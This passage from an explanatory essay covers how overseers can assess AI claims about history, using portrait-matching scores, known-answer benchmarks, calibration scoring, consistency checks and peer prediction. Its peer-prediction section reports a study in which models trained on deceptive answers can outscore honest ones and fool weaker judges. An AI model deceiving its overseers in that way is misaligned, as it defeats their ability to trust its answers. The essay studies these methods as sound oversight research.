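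The historian was struck that Henry Howard scored higher against his sister than against himself, even though the same artist made both drawings of him at about the same time. The researchers attribute this to his change of pose between the drawings, which they say lowers the score. This is reasonable, but it creates a problem for their main result. The woman in the labelled drawing is in profile, whereas the unnamed woman and the young Elizabeth both look out at the viewer. The labelled drawing may have scored 1.5 points lower because of the angle of the head.

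Ugail responds to doubts about single scores by saying that the pattern across many faces matters more. Davies told the BBC that Anne's relatives "cluster" and that drawings of people unrelated to her do not. This is the best evidence for the method, but the unrelated sitters included Thomas More, Thomas Wyatt and the elderly archbishop William Warham. A bearded poet or an old man would probably look unlike a young woman whether or not they were related, so unrelated women of Anne's age would be a better test.

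The software placed a drawing labelled as Lady Vaux, a woman outside the family, among the Boleyns and Howards. The researchers suggest that the sitter may be Anne's sister, Mary Boleyn. The historian objects that Holbein also drew Lady Vaux's husband, and that the paper suggests the two drawings were a pair. If the label is right, the match is a false positive and its score belongs in the distribution for strangers. Reclassifying her as a relative would then hide the error and make the method look more accurate than it is.

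### From scores to odds

The drawings include too few securely identified relatives of Anne to measure either distribution, so any calculation has to use assumed figures. The table is based on assumed average scores of 77 for pictures of relatives and 70 for pictures of strangers. Both sets of scores are assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of each set fall within 5 points of its average. For each drawing, the table gives the number of pairs, out of 1,000 pairs of relatives and 1,000 pairs of strangers, that would score within half a point of that drawing's score.

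| Score against Elizabeth | Among 1,000 pairs of relatives | Among 1,000 pairs of strangers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.9 (unnamed drawing) | 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 75.4 (labelled drawing) | 76 | 45 | 1.7 |

On these assumptions, both scores support kinship with Elizabeth. If exactly one of the drawings shows Anne and the other shows a woman unrelated to Elizabeth, the scores favour the unnamed drawing by 2.6 divided by 1.7, or about 1.5 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would end at 60% for the unnamed drawing and 40% for the labelled one. A few points of error from pose or medium could reverse this small shift.

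But Davies and colleagues do not believe the other woman is unrelated. If she is Anne's mother, she is Elizabeth's grandmother, and both drawings should score as relatives. USA Art News' *A.I. Identifies Holbein Drawing as Possible Portrait of Anne Boleyn* reports that they consider a score of 75 consistent with a grandmother and granddaughter. So the 1.5-point gap has to distinguish a mother from a grandmother. If grandmothers average 75 and mothers 77, with the same spread, the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1, which turns even odds into 53% against 47%.

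Even odds are also too high for the unnamed drawing, because its sitter could have been someone else altogether. If ten women unrelated to Elizabeth were each as likely as Anne to have sat for it, the prior odds on Anne would be 1 to 10. Multiplying by 2.6 would give odds of 2.6 to 10, a probability of about 21%. The score would roughly double the probability, but the sitter would still probably not be Anne.

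A match score also proves less when someone searches more faces. On the same assumptions, a stranger has about an 8% chance of scoring 76.9 or more against Elizabeth. Thirteen of Holbein's sitters in the study are unidentified. If thirteen strangers were compared with her and their scores were independent, the chance that at least one reached 76.9 would be about 68%. Davies says that documents led her to this drawing before the software did, which makes the problem smaller in her case. The problem would be serious if a museum compared every unnamed portrait it owned with a famous queen and announced the best match.

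Davies told the Guardian that the study had "opened up the question". The scores justify another look at the drawings, but on their own they give little reason to change either caption. The conflict between the woman's appearance and the descriptions of Anne, which can be seen without software, is still the better argument against the old label.

### The Lute Player and 85.7%

People can more easily mistake a score for a probability when its makers call it one. Three known versions of *The Lute Player* have almost the same composition. Oscar Holland of CNN reports that art historians broadly agree Caravaggio painted the versions in the Hermitage Museum and the Wildenstein Collection, and that the version from Badminton House in Gloucestershire is a copy. Sotheby's sold the Badminton picture in 2001 as the work of Caravaggio's circle. In September 2025 the Swiss company Art Recognition concluded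 that Caravaggio painted it, with a probability of 85.7%, according to The Irish Times' *AI analysis finds €81,000 painting dismissed as copy is a work of Caravaggio* (2025). The company's head told The Independent that anything over 80% is very high.

Art Recognition says it can judge authenticity "based only on a photograph", according to Hyperallergic's *AI Company Says It Has Outsmarted Caravaggio Experts*. The company's analysis found a "strong match" with verified paintings by Caravaggio. Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can't tell you* explains that the score from this general kind of image classifier measures how strongly a new image resembles one group of training photographs, such as genuine works, rather than another, such as works by other people. The classifier doesn't examine the canvas, the pigments or the ownership records.

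A classifier's percentage also has starting odds built into it. A probability of 85.7% means odds of 6 to 1. If half the pictures used to train the system were Caravaggios, and its scores were perfectly calibrated for that mixture, the starting odds were 1 to 1 and the score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 6. An art historian who thought on other grounds that the odds on Caravaggio were 1 to 9 should then move to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, not 85.7%.

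Even that calculation is too favourable if the comparison group contained the wrong painters. The serious alternative to Caravaggio here is a skilled early copyist working from one of his paintings. A system could be excellent at telling Caravaggio from painters with their own styles and still be poor at detecting such a copy. If a good copy were half as likely as an original to receive this score, the ratio would be 2, and the art historian's probability would rise only from 10% to about 18%. If the reference set included the two accepted versions of *The Lute Player*, a faithful copy would resemble them no matter who painted it.

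Earlier work on Raphael by Ugail, Stork and their colleagues shows how much the meaning of a match score depends on the comparison group. Navigating.art reports that they refined a model on 49 accepted Raphaels and 49 works by other artists, and that it was 98% accurate in their validation test. That figure measures how well the model separated those two groups, not the probability that a disputed Raphael is genuine. The 49 works by other named painters could not represent every assistant or imitator who might have made a disputed work. The researchers say that a full authentication also needs ownership records, material tests and other evidence.

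Art Recognition's *Caravaggio's Lute Player* describes a separate argument for the Badminton picture. Clovis Whitfield, the art historian and dealer who owns the picture, connects details such as the window reflected in a glass carafe with an early description of Caravaggio's painting. This could help to show which composition the early writer had seen. It is weaker evidence about who painted this picture, because a careful copyist would have included the reflection too. The AI result means the picture may deserve a closer technical examination, but the percentage alone is no reason to change the attribution.

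### What to ask about any score

How much a match score proves depends first on which rival candidates the test included. In the table above, the strongest match to Holbein's unnamed woman is Mary Howard, Anne's first cousin, who wears a similar hat in her own drawing. Royal Collection Trust notes a 2024 suggestion that both drawings show Mary, but calls any identification speculative. The historian points out in the video that the study lists the score of 80.6 in a table but doesn't discuss it in the main text.

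That score would hardly help to tell the cousins apart. Suppose that two drawings of the same woman average 84, about what Henry Howard's did, and drawings of first cousins average 77, again with a spread of 5. A score of 80.6 is almost exactly halfway between them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A facial match also could not rule out a perfect lookalike. *On Galileo's self-portrait Mentioned by Thomas Salusbury* (2023) reports a close match between Galileo and an anonymous painted figure, but acknowledges that it cannot distinguish Galileo from an identical double without documents.

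The overseer also needs to know how reliably the reference examples are labelled, since a doubtful label can make the result circular. A damaged medal of 1534 is the only undisputed image of Anne from her lifetime. In 2015 the computer scientist Amit Roy-Chowdhury used it as his reference, and Gregory (2015), in *Facial Recognition Applied to Anne Boleyn*, reported that his results cast doubt on the famous portrait of her in the National Portrait Gallery. They pointed instead to a picture that others had identified as Jane Seymour, Henry's third wife. Davies and colleagues left out the medal because of the damage and used the National Portrait Gallery picture, which scored 84.4 against Elizabeth. But researchers at Hever Castle, Anne's childhood home, have proposed that its painter reused a pattern of Elizabeth's face. If so, the high score may reflect copying rather than kinship, although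 the proposed pattern dates from much later in Elizabeth's life than the Scrots portrait.

Finally, the overseer should ask for the scores of known pairs that resemble the disputed one. Davies and colleagues cite accuracy above 80% for systems that detect kinship in modern faces. If a system were right about 80% of relatives and 80% of strangers, its verdict of "related" would have a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20, or 4. People did worse in an early experiment described in *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (2020), judging kinship correctly from photographs 67% of the time on average. That gives a ratio of about 2 if they were equally good with relatives and strangers. The overlap between relatives' and strangers' scores is hard to remove because some siblings look unlike each other and some strangers look alike.

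Results from photographs may not carry over to art. Poh, George and Marcel (2025), in *ArtFace*, report that conventional face-recognition models do well on photographs but struggle with paintings, partly because artists' styles vary so much. Roy-Chowdhury made a similar point about the Holbein study in The New York Times' *A 16th-Century Sketch Claims to Depict Anne Boleyn* (2026) and called for larger training sets of faces in artworks. Davies and colleagues suggest that comparing a child with an adult, or one artist's work with another's, probably lowered the scores for comparisons with Elizabeth. This strengthens their case only if it lowered relatives' scores more than strangers', which can be tested only on pairs whose relationship is known. For the Boleyn claim, the most useful pairs would each match a chalk drawing of a woman with an oil portrait of a child by another artist, and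 would include both mothers with their children and unrelated people. Until someone has scored enough of these pairs, an overseer can treat the score of 76.9 as a reason to investigate the drawing but has no measured likelihood ratio to apply to that score.

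## Testing the AI on cases whose answers are known

The known pairs of portraits that could help interpret the Boleyn score are proxy cases, which have known answers and are used to test a method meant for cases without them. If an AI system names causes of death from written accounts, an overseer can test it on accounts of people whose cause of death a pathologist established, and count how often it is right. The count is not evidence about Alexander himself, but a system that does badly on these accounts is unlikely to do well on kings who never had an autopsy.

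Testers can get known answers in three ways. They can hide part of a complete record and score the system against what they hid, as the Chronologic benchmark did with passages from old books. They can also ask questions on which experts already agree, or ask about old claims that researchers later tested with DNA or chemical analysis.

### Causes of death checked by autopsy

In *Diagnostic Performance of a Large Language Model*, Ishida, Gonoi and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the cases of 150 adults who had died in a Japanese hospital. All of them had a CT scan after death and then an autopsy. The researchers took the diagnoses out of the medical histories and scan reports, then asked the model for the underlying cause of death, which is the disease that began the chain of events (such as lung cancer), and the immediate cause, which is the final condition (such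 as respiratory failure). For each, the model gave a first choice and two alternatives.

| What the model received | Underlying cause: first choice right | Underlying cause: one of three right | Immediate cause: first choice right | Immediate cause: one of three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical history | 69% | 78% | 52% | 74% |
| Scan report | 42% | 59% | 47% | 72% |
| Both | 78% | 85% | 61% | 82% |

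The model was given radiologists' written descriptions of the scans, not the images, so experts had already interpreted them. The comparison also slightly favours the histories, because the pathologists could read them before deciding on a cause but did not routinely look at the scans. A misleading history could therefore have led both the pathologist and the model to the same wrong cause.

The model did best with both sources, but its gain over the history alone is less certain than reported. For the underlying cause, the reported test statistic of 3.67 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.055, which is above the researchers' significance threshold of 0.0167. Some of the counts also conflict. One table lists 108 patients for whom the history and the scan report each led to the right underlying cause, but another lists only 88 for whom the scan report did. The large gap between histories and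 scan reports is probably real, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

The score also depends on which patients were included. The hospital had 204 suitable adults, but the researchers left out 54 because the autopsy had not established one or both causes. Those 54 were the cases most like historical ones. The model got the underlying cause right for 117 patients, which is 78% of the 150 it was scored on but only 57% of all 204. Some of its answers for the other 54 might have been right, but there was no way to check them.

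*Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus* (Ishida, Gonoi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, was more selective still, using 100 deaths whose causes could be diagnosed from the scans. Given only the scan reports, GPT-4o named the underlying cause correctly in 72% of cases and Claude 3 Opus in 56%. The newer model in the later study managed 42%. The models and reports differed, but choosing patients whose scans showed the cause probably explains much of the gap.

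### Letters removed on purpose

Testers can hide answers more easily in old texts, by deleting surviving letters and asking a system to restore them. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions. Like the face-recognition software AdaFace, Aeneas compares lists of numbers, in this case to find inscriptions with similar wording, dates and origins. It also suggests missing letters and a date from the text, and a Roman province from the text and a photograph.

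For gaps of up to ten characters, the right restoration was among Aeneas's top 20 suggestions 73% of the time, or 58% when the model did not know the length of the gap. The 73% does not apply to an overseer who sees only the first suggestion, because the correct text may have been the twentieth. Aeneas chose the right province out of 62 in 72% of cases, and its dates fell within 13 years of historians' date ranges. Google DeepMind also asked 23 historians to work on 60 inscriptions, and they did best when they had both the model's predictions and the similar inscriptions it had found.

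*The emperor's new clothes* (2025), a specialist's blog post, criticizes the example the developers chose to demonstrate Aeneas, an undamaged altar from Mainz whose text names the consuls of AD 211. Aeneas dated the altar to 214. The developers also deleted the words *loci pro* and had Aeneas restore them. Its first suggestion was to leave a blank, and its second was correct.

An intact, dated altar is a reasonable test for a model, since the tester has to know the answer. The better criticism is that the task was easy. According to the post, *pro* comes before *salute* in 2,920 of the latter's 2,976 occurrences in a large database, so choosing the most common preceding word would give the correct restoration 98% of the time. Proxy scores are more informative when compared with the score of a simple method like this one. Still, one badly chosen example doesn't invalidate the results on the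 whole test set.

A more independent test, reported in *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues, 2026), used 1,184 medieval legal documents from Bologna. They had never been publicly available, so they could not have been in Aeneas's original training data. The researchers deleted surviving text and scored the models on restoring it. They did not use real gaps because even an expert's confident restoration may differ from what the scribe wrote. They gave Aeneas further training on other documents from the collection, and gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a general-purpose model, examples and lists of common word pairings. The table shows how often each model's first suggestion was exactly right.

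| Deleted text | Aeneas, length known | Aeneas, length unknown | DeepSeek, length known | DeepSeek, length unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 characters | 72% | 42% | 39% | 35% |
| More than 7 characters | 29% | 6% | 14% | 13% |

Accuracy also depended on the kind of text. When the length of the gap was known, Aeneas restored 68% of gaps in the opening formulas, which vary little between documents, but only 41% in the notaries' summary notes, which are full of names and specific details. An average over easy and hard gaps can therefore hide differences that an overseer needs to know about.

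In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the mix of gap lengths in a test can inflate a model's score. About 69% of the gaps in their ancient Greek test data were only one to three characters long. On everyday papyri such as letters and receipts, their model had the right answer among its top 20 suggestions 81% of the time for gaps of up to ten characters. When they included gaps of up to 20 characters and gave every length equal weight, the figure fell to 63%. For literary papyri, it fell from 55% to 33%.

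Given the exact lengths of 200 gaps, the general-purpose models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 restored 15% and 10% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 45% for the specialised model. Newer general models may do better, but someone who asks a chatbot to restore a papyrus should not assume that it matches the published scores of specialised systems.

Hidden answers can also show how often a wrong answer looks right. In the Bologna test, a palaeographer, an expert in old handwriting, examined the models' mistakes in five documents. With the length of the gap known, they judged 24% of DeepSeek's wrong restorations and 13% of Aeneas's to be plausible in both grammar and context. In one deed the scribe had written "heirs" and DeepSeek suggested "successors". Zhang and colleagues conclude that automatic scoring underestimates the models. That is fair if the aim is to give scholars useful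 ideas, but plausible mistakes should worry an overseer who has to decide what an inscription said, because in a real gap nobody could have told that "successors" was wrong.

### Agreement with experts

Specialists have accepted answers to many historical questions for which there is no hidden text to reveal. In 2024, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues built a test from such answers in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. The answers came from Seshat, a databank that records whether each of more than 600 past societies had things like writing or particular weapons.

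HiST-LLM gives a model four choices: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. "Inferred" means that direct evidence is lacking or sparse but indirect evidence suggests presence or absence. Suppose that no written text survives from a kingdom, but its neighbours mention letters from its ruler. Seshat might list writing there as inferred present. A model that answered "present" would be marked wrong for overstating the evidence, even though both answers mean that the kingdom had writing.

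The best of seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, where guessing would give 25%. This score is the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four answers, so a model that always chose "present" would also get 25%. The models also had trouble on a version without the "inferred" category, which allowed only "present" and "absent". The best score there was 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

These results are now old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a page of scores, lists only the same seven models. It puts Llama 3.1 70B first with 53%, apparently the plain share of correct answers, which is only slightly better than the 47% or so that always answering "present" would score. Current models may do far better, since one of them scored 96.6% on the Polish history examinations. But school examinations cover better-known history than Seshat does.

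A score on HiST-LLM measures agreement with the people who compiled Seshat. Experts reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 answers, and supervised graduate research assistants supplied the rest. Hauser and colleagues expect review to change fewer than 5% of them. That would make the answer key a good record of current opinion, but current opinion can be wrong. For example, a key written in 1982 by the genetics professor Markel remembers would have given "porphyria" as George III's illness.

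An AI can also agree with experts partly because it learned from their work. Aeneas gave two likely periods for the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements: about 10 to 1 BC and AD 10 to 20. These match the two dates historians favour. But the model learned from inscriptions that historians had dated, so its answer describes their disagreement well but gives little reason to prefer either side.

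Restorations of real gaps raise the same difficulty. On everyday papyri, Apollo Restore's first choice matched the published restoration 63% of the time. McGovern and colleagues showed specialists the cases where the model and the editor disagreed, without revealing which reading was which. The specialists judged the model's reading at least as good in 37% of these disagreements. Adding these to the matches gives the claim that the model is at least as good as the editors in 77% of cases. That figure measures how convincing experts find the readings but can't show how often they are correct, since the editor and the model may both have chosen a convincing word that the scribe never wrote.

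### Claims that later evidence tested

Sometimes a test becomes possible after people have argued over a claim for decades. Several modern writers doubted that the Black Death was plague and suggested anthrax or a viral haemorrhagic fever instead. In 2011, Kirsten Bos, Verena Schuenemann and colleagues reconstructed the genome of the plague bacterium from people buried at East Smithfield, a London cemetery for victims of the epidemic. A tester could now give an AI system fourteenth-century descriptions of the disease, ask for the probability of each proposed cause, and check the figure for plague.

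Beethoven's hair shows why the tester should look at the reasoning as well as the answer. Around 2000, researchers found high levels of lead in a lock of hair thought to be his, and many people concluded that he had lead poisoning. In 2023, Tristan Begg and colleagues used DNA to show that the lock came from a woman. They also authenticated five other locks, which were the source of the hepatitis B finding. In 2024, Nader Rifai and colleagues found high lead levels in two of those five.

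A system that told someone in 2022 that Beethoven had been heavily exposed to lead would have been right, but its evidence would have come from hair that wasn't his. A test that marked only the answer would give the system full credit, but would be a poor guide to how it might handle another relic of doubtful origin.

Later evidence can also measure how reliable a whole method is. Paget's disease makes bones grow large and weak, and specialists have often diagnosed it in old skeletons by eye. Garnett and Lewis (2022), in *The potential for over diagnosis of Paget’s disease of bone*, examined 53 adults from one cemetery in Surrey. They suspected the disease in eight and rejected five of those after X-rays. Dagrosa and Van Schaik (2026), in *Characterization and diagnosis of Paget Disease of Bone in historical individuals*, cite this 62.5% rate of overdiagnosis and say that much of the literature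 on how common the disease was rests on unreliable foundations. With only eight suspected cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 25% and 90%.

Judging by eye can still be useful even if the 62.5% error rate is accurate. Suppose the X-rays were right and the examiners missed nobody. They then suspected all three people who had the disease and five of the 50 (10%) who did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. Because the prior odds were only 3 to 50, the odds that a suspected person had the disease were 30 to 50, a probability of 37.5%. In a group where half the people had the disease, the same examiners would be right about 91% of the time when they suspected it. An error rate measured on proxy cases therefore carries over to the target cases only if the condition is about as common in both.

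Late evidence does not always settle a question. Akermane‐Pokšāne, Ķimsis and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Exploration of Computed‐Tomographic and Ancient‐DNA Data of an Iron Age Skull*, studied a tenth-century woman from Latvia whose skull has several holes. They set out in advance what they would expect to find if she had cancer that had spread to the bone, multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) or tuberculosis. The CT scan favoured cancer that had spread, but the DNA gave a weak signal of tuberculosis. They could rule out only one common form of myeloma. A tester therefore can't mark either "cancer" or "tuberculosis" as correct, though a system that gave one of them a 95% probability would deserve suspicion.

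### Scoring confidence on ten cases

Counting correct answers ignores how sure the system was of each one. An overseer can use proxy cases to check this too, by asking for a probability with every answer. The table gives invented results for ten patients whose causes of death the tester knows.

| Patient | Stated confidence | Was the answer correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
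| 2 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 5 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 6 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 8 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 9 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| 10 | 60% | No | 0.36 |

To check calibration, the overseer groups the answers by stated confidence. The system was right about three of the five patients in the 60% group, so its confidence matched its accuracy there. It was also right about three of five in the 90% group, where it was overconfident.

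The Brier score combines all ten answers into one number. For each answer, the overseer writes the confidence as a decimal and subtracts it from 1 if the answer was correct or from 0 if it was wrong, then squares the result. For patient 4, this is (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = 2.85 ÷ 10 = 0.285

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. This system scored worse than it would have by giving every answer a confidence of 50%, which would score 0.25 and convey nothing about its reliability. A constant confidence of 60% would have scored 0.24. This rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, whereas plain accuracy treats them like any other mistake and gives no credit for declining to answer.

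Ten cases are enough to show the arithmetic but not to judge a system. Even a perfectly calibrated system would get three or fewer right out of five answers given at 90% confidence about 8% of the time. If a system got only 30 right out of 50 at that confidence, bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### Why known cases are easier

The weakest step is assuming that a good score on cases with known answers justifies trusting an answer that can't be checked, because cases with known answers are usually better documented. The histories in the autopsy studies, like those of Hampton's outpatients, came from doctors who could question the patient. In the Bologna documents, the real gaps that the experts could not fill had a median length of nine characters, compared with six for those they could. The tests on deleted passages also excluded the longest gaps.

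Cases with known answers tend to be recent, so the likely causes of death differ from those in the distant past. Cancer was the underlying cause in more than half of the 150 deaths in the 2025 autopsy study. In the 2024 study, infection was the underlying cause in only one death out of 100. A model could do well on such patients by recognising cancer and heart disease, yet still be poor at telling typhoid from malaria in ancient Babylon.

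Many known answers are in the training data. A model asked today what caused the Black Death can repeat the DNA result without reasoning from medieval descriptions. Hauser and colleagues consider this problem less serious for HiST-LLM because their test mainly measures factual recall. That is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but an overseer testing how well a system reasons from thin evidence has to make sure it isn't remembering the answer.

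Finally, only some kinds of claim can ever be checked. Plague and hepatitis B leave DNA in remains, and lead stays in hair, but if Socrates had seizures, they left nothing anyone could test. Even if a system had a perfect record on infections and poisons, an overseer would have learned very little about its diagnoses of epilepsy or melancholy.

### Choosing proxies and discounting the score

Good proxies resemble the target in the evidence available, the possible answers and how common each answer is. For Alexander's death, an overseer might start with patients who died of a short feverish illness in places where typhoid and malaria are common, and whose cause of death an autopsy confirmed. Someone who does not know the diagnoses should then cut each history down to what an ancient writer might have recorded, such as age, the number of days of fever and where the patient felt pain. Someone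 who knew the diagnoses might unintentionally keep the most telling symptoms.

The overseer can run the system on both the full and the shortened histories. If it is right 75% of the time with the full ones and 40% with the shortened ones, removing the evidence lowered its accuracy by 35 percentage points. Some histories should leave out so much that no doctor could choose between the causes, so that the overseer can check whether the system's confidence falls as it should.

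Unpublished cases, like the Bologna documents, are the best protection against a system answering from memory. When the overseer has to use a famous case, they can first ask the question with the medical evidence removed. If a system is told only that a composer died in Vienna in 1827 and still answers "hepatitis B", it is drawing on memory. Removing names, dates and places helps, though a distinctive set of symptoms may still identify the person.

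The overseer should look first at the score for the cases closest to the target, not the overall average. Someone restoring a gap of roughly ten characters in a Bologna document, where the exact length is uncertain, should start from Aeneas's 6% score on such gaps, not its 51% score on all gaps of known length. LaTa, another model in the same test, would be a better choice because it restored 18% of these longer gaps correctly.

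The target will still differ from even the closest proxies, so the score needs a further discount:

expected accuracy = (*w* × proxy accuracy) + ((1 − *w*) × fallback accuracy)

Here *w* is the probability that the system works as well on the target as it did on the proxies. The fallback accuracy is how often it would be right if its skill did not carry over at all. Suppose the system was right on 50% of the shortened histories, and the fallback is a blind guess among ten equally likely causes, which would be right 10% of the time. The expected accuracy is then 20% if *w* is one quarter, 30% if it is one half, and 40% if it is three quarters.

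No experiment can determine *w* for an unverifiable claim, so the overseer should try several values and see whether the decision changes. In this example it would not, because the answer is more likely wrong than right even at the most generous value. The result already reflects the evidence the system used, so multiplying it by the likelihood ratio of the same symptoms would count them twice.

Low scores on known cases are a more reliable guide to how a system will do on unknown cases than high scores are. If a system names the right disease for only one in five recent patients when given shortened medical histories, it has little chance of doing better with a king whose symptoms we know from writers who lived centuries after him.

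## Comparing answers when no answer is known

Proxy cases can't show whether a system is right about Alexander himself, but an overseer can still compare the system's answers with each other, with those of other systems, or with the judgements of specialists who each know part of the subject. These comparisons can expose errors, but only under assumptions that may fail for historical claims.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

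Forecasters face a similar problem, because nobody can check a prediction about 2028 until 2028. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring forecasts by whether they are consistent with each other. If a system gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election, at least one figure is too high, whoever wins. They tested ten consistency rules, including that two wordings of one question should get the same probability and that a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. By the second rule, "typhoid killed Alexander" can't be more probable than "an infection killed Alexander".

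Suppose an overseer asks a system how likely it is that the underlying cause of Alexander's death was typhoid, how likely that it was malaria, and how likely that it was anything else. They ask each question in a separate conversation, since a system that can see its earlier figures can easily make the next one fit. They then ask again in different words. Finally, they ask how likely Alexander's fever would have been, under each explanation, to come in regular attacks, as malarial fever often does. The answers in this example are invented.

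| Cause of death | Probability | Probability after rewording | Chance of regular attacks if this was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoid | 55% | 50% | 10% |
| Malaria | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Anything else | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 120% | 100% | |

Exactly one of the three explanations must be true, so their probabilities should total 100%. The first set totals 120%. Suppose the system bought three tickets at prices matching its probabilities, 55p, 40p and 25p, and each ticket paid £1 if its explanation was true. The system would spend £1.20 and get back £1, however Alexander died. Dividing every figure by 1.2 would give 46%, 33% and 21%, which total 100%, but the overseer still wouldn't know which of the original figures was wrong.

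The second set passes this check, but the rewording moved malaria by 10 points when the question had not changed. The last column allows a harder check. On the reworded figures, the overall probability of regular attacks should be

(0.50 × 0.10) + (0.30 × 0.70) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.30

If the system says 50% when asked directly, its answers conflict, even though each looks reasonable on its own.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this harder check on seven models, using invented problems with exact correct probabilities. Some were inspection logs of a machine with three possible faults. The models nearly always passed simple checks on totals, and their failures came when they had to reason through a hidden fact, such as which fault was present. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than two percentage points from the figures their other answers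 implied. In every model, larger conflicts tended to accompany larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62 (1 would mean the two always rose together). Part of this link is unavoidable, because if two routes lead to different probabilities, at least one probability is wrong.

Some conflicts arise only because a model's answers are unstable. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings and found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large conflicts on average. GLM's conflicts mostly changed with the wording, while more of Gemini's stayed the same, so averaging several answers would reduce GLM's conflicts more. An overseer who finds a conflict can ask each question several times in different words, and should worry more if the conflict remains.

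Consistent models tend to be more accurate, but the strength of the link depends on the check. Once the events had happened, Paleka and colleagues compared each model's consistency with its Brier score. On questions from forecasting websites, consistency on a check of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy, while consistency on a check that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 100% had a correlation of 0.60. On questions made from news articles, the figures were 0.71 and −0.36. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, later measured how much a bettor could be sure of winning from 15 models' forecasts of share prices. The more consistent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though accuracy varied little between models. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make forecasts ten times as inconsistent,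 so an overseer should leave them out.

A system can pass these checks without any information about the past. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always gives a probability of 50% passes several of them. When they made a model's forecasts more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. Andrews and Sarkar note that complete certainty is also consistent. A system that gave George III's porphyria a probability of 100% in every wording, and every other illness zero, would pass all the checks. A pass is therefore only weak evidence that the figures are right, though a failure proves that at least one is wrong if the overseer has set up the questions correctly.

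### Answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction compares the answers of several respondents and rewards answers that help predict the others. In a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted.

Suppose ten specialists say whether a portrait shows a certain queen. Six say yes and four say no, but all ten had predicted eight yeses and two noes. The score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share. In base 2, this gives:

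score for "no" = log₂(40% ÷ 20%) = 1

score for "yes" = log₂(60% ÷ 80%) = −0.42

The minority answer wins, which could happen if all ten know the traditional label but only four have noticed that the dress is too late for the queen. Those four expect to be outnumbered, so their answer is more common than anyone predicted. In the full method, respondents also earn points for accurate predictions, which discourages them from predicting dishonestly to help their own answer.

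The method rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion can treat it as evidence that others hold it too, so they should expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. This argument assumes that the respondents share the same background beliefs and draw sensible conclusions from their own opinions. It also works best in a large group, so ten respondents are too few.

Prelec designed the method to reward honest opinions, which can still be wrong. Suppose ten doctors had been asked in 1982 what illness George III had, and eight had said porphyria, but all ten had predicted that only six would. Porphyria would have scored 0.42 and the alternatives −1. The method would have favoured a mistaken theory because more doctors chose it than they had predicted.

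In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted peer prediction to score language models' answers without anyone having to supply the correct answer. Several models answer a question, and another model, the predictor, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another's. If the predictor gives model B's answer a probability of 10% at first and 40% after reading model A's answer, model A earns log₂(40% ÷ 10%), or 2 points. If the probability falls to 5% instead, model A loses a point.

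Qiu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor was only about a sixtieth of the model's size. But when models directly judged answers from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, they did worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that a weak predictor can't solve the problem itself and relies heavily on the answer it is given, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a lower score.

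These results don't carry over well to history. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method can also favor deceptive models. In one test with four models, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones whenever they made up at least half of the group, although a smaller predictor was less prone to this. Honest models can cause the same problem. If most of them have learned the same popular theory, their answers will predict each other well whether or not the theory is true.

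### Ruling answers out

A specialist who doesn't know what killed a patient may still be able to rule out some causes. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who rules out heart disease without knowing the true diagnosis, and shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements alone.

For each case, the overseer lists the possible answers and assigns each one to a different specialist. They then pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is the right one. Suppose there are four possible causes of death and the specialist says no in 200 cases. In 20 of these, or 10%, the specialist has ruled out the very cause the AI system named. The system must have been wrong more often than that, because a wrong answer has only a one in three chance of being the one the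 specialist was asked about. Multiplying 10% by three gives an error rate of 30%, so the system's estimated accuracy is 70%. With *K* possible answers, the formula is:

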